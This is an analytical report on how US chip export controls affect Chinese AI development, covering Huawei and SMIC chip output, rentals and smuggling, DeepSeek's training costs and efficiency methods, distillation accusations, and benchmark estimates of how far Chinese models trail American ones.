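Still, the rule seems to be having an effect. Bankers are reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based company that would supply computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most Chinese labs' remote access.

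### What Huawei and SMIC can make

If renting becomes harder, Chinese developers will depend more on Huawei. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce.

Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips together. One of its current systems links 384 chips, and it plans one with 8,192. But links between distant chips in the larger system can become congested, so its real performance depends a lot on the software.

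Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei said its chips would support DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, and Reuters reported that they had handled some of its training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that this could mean the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of pieces of text, or only the cheaper refinement afterwards.

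DeepSeek now plans to use Ascend 950s as the main hardware for V5, which it aims to release in 2027. The Wall Street Journal's sources say training has already begun. If V5 succeeds, it would be strong evidence that Huawei's chips can support large-scale training, which was in doubt after R2, but it wouldn't show that China has enough of them. In mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, reportedly to free up chips for training.

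SMIC makes most of the processors for the new Ascend chips. Asia Society estimates that SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is about a third of TSMC's for chips of the same class, and that its production costs are 40% to 50% higher. The cost figure probably refers to whole wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips. If so, each working chip would cost more than four times as much to make as TSMC's.

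Yield also affects chip design. If fatal defects were scattered at random, with an average of one per five square centimetres of silicon, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre processors would have none, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre processors. Huawei reduced the size of its processors by roughly this much between its 910C and its 950, probably so that more of SMIC's output would be usable.

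### Why tools and memory may matter more than chips

In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the historian Chris Miller concluded that restrictions on chipmaking tools had significantly slowed China's chip industry, but that restrictions on finished chips had not stopped Chinese labs from making very competitive models.

The most important tool is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. SMIC was due to receive its first one in 2019, but the Netherlands blocked the sale under American pressure. Without it, SMIC has to print the same layer in several passes with older machines, which is slower and causes more errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using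 for its next generation of chips.

Miller thinks that with these machines SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. That may be too confident, since Samsung and Intel have the machines and still trail TSMC badly. Even so, tool controls are likely to work better than chip controls, because stopping a lithography machine from reaching China reduces its supply by thousands of chips a year rather than just one. Each machine also weighs 165 tons, costs over $100 million and has only a handful of possible buyers, so it would be very hard to divert through a country such as Malaysia.

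In the largest known breach of the export controls, which lasted until 2024, a shell company illegally obtained more than two million TSMC-made processors for Huawei. An Ascend 910C needs two of these processors, so two million could make a million 910Cs, with the computing power of about 770,000 H100s. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the finished chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. It also means that much of the "Chinese-made" compute in the table came from Taiwan.

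Miller cited testimony by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate was four times as high. Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference, though Lutnick may have been wrong.

Memory is now the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, it thinks about 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and 750,000 will use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The forecast depends heavily on how quickly CXMT, China's main memory maker, can expand.

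CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* agrees with Castro that the controls have sped up the growth of China's own chip industry. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, and the research firm TrendForce forecasts that Chinese companies will supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. The forecast is weaker evidence of growth, because Huawei's share rises automatically when Nvidia can't sell. The toolmakers' gain is more significant, though CSIS thinks much of it involves equipment for older types of chip.

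CSIS also cites reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built a working extreme ultraviolet machine, partly from old ASML components. The machine is a prototype, still far from mass production, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to be ready until after 2030. If they were ready much earlier, the strongest part of the controls would weaken quickly.

### How the total compares with American compute

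The 2.8 million H100 equivalents estimated by ChinaTalk are about 14% of the 20 million in the world, or 9% without the rented chips. Epoch AI reached a similar figure from customs records, finding that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75% and 15%, but it covered only the large systems its researchers could identify, so comparing the two studies doesn't prove that China's share fell.

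Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own about 71% of the world's AI compute. On average, each has about as much as all Chinese developers combined, including the compute those developers rent. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The gap is probably growing. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is greater than the world's stock at the time of ChinaTalk's count. If China gained only Huawei's 2026 output, its share would fall from 14% to below 9%. More smuggling, renting or H200 deliveries would make the fall smaller.

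The controls closed some routes much sooner than others:

| Route | When it was open | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Until October 2023 | Closed |
| TSMC processors through a shell company | Until 2024 | Closed, as far as anyone knows |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory | Until December 2024 | Smuggling continues, stockpile nearly gone |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | Washington reopened sales in mid-2025, then Beijing restricted imports |
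| H200 | Since January 2026 | Legal with a licence, few deliveries |
| Large rentals abroad | Until November 2026 | Licence needed, with 90 days' grace for existing data centres |
| Small rentals abroad | Throughout | Open |
| Smuggled finished chips | Throughout | Illegal, and now harder through five countries |

Rentals weakened the export controls most, because they remained allowed for three years after the 2023 rule and became China's largest single source of compute. Even so, ending them completely would cut China's compute by 36%, which by the simple estimate would set it back only about three months if algorithms improve sixfold a year. The effect on the best labs could be larger, because they relied on rented chips for their most demanding training.

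Smuggling is now the most important banned route to advanced chips that the US government has been unable to stop. Nvidia offers customers optional software it has built that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to this year's defence bill, could make location checks compulsory. Nvidia has opposed proposals to require them.

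## What DeepSeek's low-cost models show

Counting a developer's chips doesn't show what it can do with them. The most debated case is DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that released two open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Both came close to leading American models on many tests, and DeepSeek said V3 cost only $5.6 million to train. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% as investors wondered whether AI companies would keep buying so many chips.

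### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. An updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the same kind of calculation for R1, which is V3 with further training in reasoning.

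| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, learning to handle long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final refinement | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

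The R1 stages cost $294,000 in total, on top of the cost of V3, the finished model that R1 starts from. Some headlines mistakenly gave the $294,000 as the cost of the whole model.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is the price of renting the training chips for about 57 days. The V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data, and the figure also omits salaries and the cost of obtaining data. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth roughly $1 billion, or about $20,000 each. At that price, buying the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million. If the reports are right, the training run used only about 4% of the company's chips.

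The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final training run for someone who already knows exactly what to do, but it's a bad guide to what a new company would need to spend to compete with DeepSeek.

### Checking the compute by hand

Anyone can check whether the chip-hours are plausible. A common rule, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models, estimates training compute as

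$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

N is the number of weights the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Each weight needs about two operations to process a token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the weight should change. V3 uses 37 billion weights on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

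$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Dividing this by the hours of main training gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 35% of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers and 17% of its top speed with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the computation. Both rates are believable, so DeepSeek didn't need a secret cluster to train V3 in the time it reported. The check can't catch every falsehood because, as Amodei points out, outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens.

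The result also matters for domestic regulation, because laws that rely on compute thresholds could miss a model of similar ability. V3's training compute is a third of the 10^25-operation threshold in the EU's AI Act and a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), more than 11 times as many as V3. The same rule implies that Llama trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, close to V3's total. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from how many weights each model uses per token, since Llama uses all 405 billion for every token.

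This comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because Meta deliberately kept a standard design and relied on better data and more compute, and because V3 came out five months later. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, five months of progress would halve the compute required. The best American models would make a fairer comparison, but their developers don't publish how much compute they used. However, V3 beat every other open model, including Llama, in most of DeepSeek's own tests, so it achieved more with a fraction of the compute. Even after allowing for the five months, the saving in compute is more than fivefold.

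### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small specialised networks and one that every token passes through. For each token, the model picks the eight specialised networks that seem most useful and ignores the rest. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 5.5% of them for each token. This design reduces arithmetic but needs more memory, because the unused weights must still be stored.

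DeepSeek also compressed V3's attention memory. A language model stores information about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. V3 stores a shortened version of this information and expands it when needed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 uses 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This makes V3 much cheaper to run but has less effect on the cost of training.

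Low-precision arithmetic helps with both. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This doubles the speed in theory but risks larger rounding errors. One unusually large number can force the chip to round all its neighbours coarsely, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up many 8-bit products. In one test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials with smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

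The slow links between chips were the hardest problem. Inside a server, an H800 exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for an H100. V3's expert networks sit on many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back. Without special measures, moving the data took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek wrote software that does the arithmetic for one batch of text while another batch's data is moving. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, and it avoided a common method of splitting single calculations across several chips because that method needs very fast links.

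Avoiding that method is the clearest response to the export rules, since Zhao and colleagues attribute the choice directly to the H800's limited links. The other two communication measures would also help on unrestricted chips, because connections between servers are always slower than connections within them. Any laboratory would want the remaining measures. Mixture of experts is also older than the controls, and the V3 report compares DeepSeek's version with a design from 2021.

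### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more inventive?

In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor treats DeepSeek as evidence that a shortage of chips is speeding up Chinese AI. American developers can add more chips, so they have less reason to use them efficiently. When China eventually makes its own advanced chips, it will have both plenty of compute and the methods its engineers invented when compute was scarce.

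Chan (2026) gave some support for this, testifying to a congressional committee that efficiency was much more central to research at Chinese laboratories than at American ones, largely out of necessity. But Villasenor needs a stronger claim, that DeepSeek did better with restricted chips than it would have done with as many as it wanted, and V3 doesn't show that. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) makes the good point that if having less compute led to better innovation, the leaders in AI would be small startups rather than companies that have invested more than $500 million in AI chips. A shortage gives engineers a reason to find better methods, but it also leaves them fewer chips for testing their ideas.

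DeepSeek's own people describe the chip shortage as a hindrance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, saying that the company's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but installed only about 2,000, which they blame on "policy and regulatory constraints". That phrase is vague and could include Chinese rules. Still, DeepSeek presumably wanted more chips, since it designed the network for eight times as many as it installed.

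### Did the controls come too late?

Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND adviser, thinks Washington was too slow to restrict the H800. Swanson and Tobin's *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* reports that he had "no doubt" DeepSeek would have found V3 harder to release if the government had acted sooner. RAND adds that the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month of the October 2022 rule but took until October 2023 to fix it. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the ban.

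Without H800s, DeepSeek might have used H20s, which have about 15% of the arithmetic speed. On 2,048 H20s, V3's main training would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. DeepSeek could have avoided the delay with nearly 14,000 H20s, but at much greater expense. (The H20's faster links would have recovered some of the difference.)

But DeepSeek also had at least 10,000 A100s, which it had bought before any controls existed. Together, these had roughly one and a half times the 16-bit speed of the 2,048 H800s. The A100 can't do the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used, and the company presumably needed those chips for other work. Even so, it might have been able to train something like V3 on them. An earlier ban on the H800 would have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, but it's far from certain that the ban would have prevented the model.

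Goodrich said, "You can't control what's already there." This is a good reason not to judge export controls by models trained soon after the controls begin. The argument weakens every year, because old chips wear out and fall further behind new ones.

### Was V3 just on the normal curve?

Dario Amodei argues that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. He also thinks V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and he calls some of its engineering impressive. He compares V3 with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's to train". DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers a single training run, so it isn't comparable to the billions that American companies spend on their entire operations.

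Amodei's argument mostly works. If costs fall fourfold a year, a comparable model should be 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper after seven to ten months. Amodei allows another factor of two because V3 was less capable than Sonnet, so V3 would be on the trend if it cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less. If Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper and on the trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper and clearly ahead of it. Amodei won't give the exact number, so nobody outside Anthropic can settle this. Compared with Llama, V3 was well ahead of the trend, probably because Meta hadn't adopted savings that other American developers had.

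Anthropic also has a stake in the answer because it sells models that compete with DeepSeek's. It benefits from controls that hold DeepSeek back, and from customers believing that DeepSeek hasn't found a much cheaper way to make AI. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it's a reason to be careful with the parts that depend on Anthropic's private figures.

Amodei goes further and says that the controls are working, but V3 is weak evidence for this. By his own account, DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the big American developers and wasn't substantially more short of resources than they were. If so, V3 is little guide to how a company would do if the controls seriously restricted it. He expected the real test to come in 2026 and 2027, when the best models would need millions of chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese developers together already had access to about 2.8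 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, though no single company had close to that many.

Good engineering, on top of the normal trend of falling costs, best explains V3's low cost. DeepSeek probably had the chips it needed because the ban came late and it still had older stock. The claim that the controls backfired has the least support, because the biggest savings came from methods that companies with plenty of chips also want.

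Cheap methods make export controls harder to rely on. DeepSeek published its methods and weights. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Swanson and Tobin that cheaper AI would help everyone from small American businesses to North Korean hackers.

### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by learning from another developer's model. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. The teacher's owner has already paid for the expensive training, and only the text of the answers has to cross a border, which chip controls don't prevent.

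DeepSeek has shown with its own models how little compute distillation takes. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning, and used them to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, less than one three-thousandth of what V3 trained on. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training the largest student, with 70 billion weights, took at most about 5 × 10^21 operations, roughly one six-hundredth of V3's compute. But Alibaba or Meta had already trained each student at great expense, so distillation can improve a good model with little compute but can't create one from scratch.

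In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used networks of resellers to get around American companies' regional blocks. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

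The agencies also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. The objection is fair in principle, but DeepSeek may have paid little for the data. If answers cost $10 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $50,000, less than 1% of the reported total. The answers may have been worth more to DeepSeek than they cost, since producing them without the American models could have taken far more money and time.

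The evidence against DeepSeek's original models is weaker than the advisory suggests. The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. Those eight can't have contributed to the models that shook the stock market in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released under the same names. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did come out early enough to have been used, and Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that OpenAI was already investigating DeepSeek in early 2025.

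A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that in July Chinese officials had privately defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

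Distillation is a standard technique, and American companies use it too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. The American complaint is stronger about fake accounts and broken terms of use than about distillation itself.

It's hard to say how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain their progress, because they have also published innovations that American researchers recognise. R1 partly supports this view. More than two thirds of its reported compute went to R1-Zero, which learned mainly by attempting problems and getting rewards for correct answers, not by imitating another model's reasoning. But DeepSeek built R1-Zero from V3 and hasn't published all of V3's training data.

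The Reuters investigation, which covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, also concluded that distillation can't copy a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. But distillation could still weaken the controls considerably. If it halved the compute a Chinese developer needed, it would shorten the delay by nearly five months in the simple estimate, the same effect as doubling the developer's chips. Distillation probably helps developers more with catching up than with overtaking, because the model being trained needs a stronger model to learn from.

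American developers are better placed than export officials to stop distillation because they can see who is using their models. The advisory recommends that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. The last measure is risky because a developer that guesses wrong will give an honest customer worse answers without telling them.

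### From V3 to V4

After V3, DeepSeek kept reducing the compute its models need. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek's newer method, sparse attention, compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones. Chan reports that Z.ai has adopted it too, so one company's efficiency gains can spread quickly among Chinese developers.

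DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes it as close to the frontier and optimised to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and CAISI has since tested its abilities and price. DeepSeek had written software to get around the weaknesses of a restricted Nvidia chip for V3, and did the same for a Chinese chip with V4, although running a model on Huawei's chips is easier than training it on them.

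V4 makes it harder to argue that DeepSeek has stayed near the frontier only because the 2022 rule failed to ban H800 sales to China. Those sales had been illegal for two and a half years when V4 came out. DeepSeek could still have been using H800s it already owned, and Chinese developers had since found other sources of computing power, including H20s, rented chips and, by some accounts, banned Blackwells.

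But V4 doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. The same Brookings commentary, which argues that America has lost the Chinese chip market for good, says that Chinese models are months behind because the controls limit their developers' compute. It adds that those developers would be delighted to have more American chips. If efficient software had made advanced chips unnecessary, Chinese companies would have little reason to want them.

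## How far Chinese models trail and whether controls explain it

If a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, their models should trail American ones measurably. They do trail, but estimates of the gap vary widely. In May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind on a public leaderboard in March.

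The 2.7% gap means very little, because ratings like these start from an arbitrary number. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without making any model better or worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, about 40 points above the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 40-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The gap on this leaderboard had grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed by about six points, or 0.4%.

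### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 400 extra points of ability multiply its odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 1,260, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. The American model closest to V4's level was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

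| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | Yes | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
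| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on mathematics tests, but these are too easy to reveal much, since even the small and cheap GPT-5.4 mini scores at least 90% on each. V4 falls far behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and hacking tests.

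V4 probably trails by more on the harder tests because they separate strong models from weaker ones better. The questions in PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are private, so the gap could also mean that DeepSeek trained V4 to do well on public tests. That explanation is less convincing because GPT-5.4 mini drops just as sharply, from 73% on the public software test to 41% on PortBench, and V4 trails by even more on the hacking challenges, which are public.

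The same unevenness appeared in November 2025, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot. The model beat GPT-5 on one maths contest, 93% to 92%, but solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 solved 74%.

A single ability score hides this pattern and depends on how CAISI weights the tests. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test were the only tests V4 took in their subjects, so each counts for a fifth of its result, while the three maths contests share a fifth. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the challenges. An index made up mostly of maths and science would put V4 much closer to the frontier.

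The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It also points out that CAISI's results showed a widening gap, while an independent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The suspicion has some basis. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". Outsiders also can't inspect CAISI's private test questions.

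On the other hand, CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running V4 properly. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a smaller gap. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. An agency determined to flatter American companies would probably not have published that finding. The two results aren't strictly comparable, though, because the GLM-5.2 report didn't test abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest areas.

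### Are Chinese models cheaper?

CAISI compared V4's price with GPT-5.4 mini's, because no other American model was close to V4 in both ability and price per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a much larger saving. V4 cost $0.28 per hacking task, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Much of the difference comes from the choice of comparison, since Opus is an expensive model and GPT-5.4 mini is a cheap one. V4 is good value, but American companies also sell cheap models of similar overall ability.

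Low prices are also weak evidence of efficient engineering. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, describes a price war among Chinese developers and thinks the industry might stay unprofitable until 2030. Investors may therefore be partly subsidizing the low prices.

### Months behind and points behind

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. To measure how far Chinese models trail on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to when the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

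This count looks backward, so the lag in months would stay the same even if an American company released a far better model tomorrow. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) uses a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index to put Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But if trends continued, Chinese models wouldn't match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after it appeared.

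The choice of index affects the estimated gap even more. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 found that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of that index. Moonshot's published results for K3 also focused heavily on agent tasks and included none on hacking, biology or long documents.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the Epoch AI index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning training. Seven months of progress adds about eight points at the faster rate, up from 3.5 at the slower one. In 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, although the lag was only four months.

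### The hacking tests of July 2026

A lag is most clearly useful in hacking, because it gives software companies time to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on a long simulated attack. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a four-month-old American model, so the two governments' tests agree fairly well.

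The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In one, the models had to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

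The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. The simulation had no active defenders, and the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

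K3 came out only three months after Mythos Preview, so its failure to match the best American models is expected if Chinese models lag by four to seven months. A better test of whether the gap has widened is whether a Chinese model can match Mythos Preview by November.

Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that Z.ai said in August that its GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. But Z.ai has previously claimed more than outside tests showed. It said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI then found that the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% scored by the older Opus 4.6.

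### Measurements since September

The most recent figures differ as widely as the earlier ones. According to Mint, Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models trailed by only 3% on LiveBench, another benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. But differences shrink as scores approach 100, and only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

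On 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware reported a far bigger gap on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, K3 had ranked third. Part of the change comes from tests recently added to the index on which Chinese models did worse, including one for made-up facts. The rest comes from better American models.

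Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is stronger than Opus 5.5, so the full gap is probably larger. Tom's Hardware forecasts that it could reach nine months.

The estimates that put the gap at four to eight months deserve the most trust, because they come from broad sets of tests that include hard ones. Near-parity appears mainly on tests too easy to separate the best models, or on scales where a percentage means little. By the end of November, the gap was more likely growing than shrinking.

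### What would the gap be without the controls?

None of these measurements can show whether export controls explain the lag. Epoch AI's scores begin in January 2023, three months after the first chip rule, so there are no scores from before the controls to compare them with. The lag was also longest near the start, when the controls had had the least time to work. American companies' head start more likely explains that early lag.

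A fairly steady gap could mean that the controls work, because Chinese developers might have caught up without them. The controls could also have no effect, if Chinese companies trail because they lack money or researchers. If Chinese developers mostly copy American models, the lag is the time it takes to copy them, and extra chips might not help much until the developers tried to take the lead.

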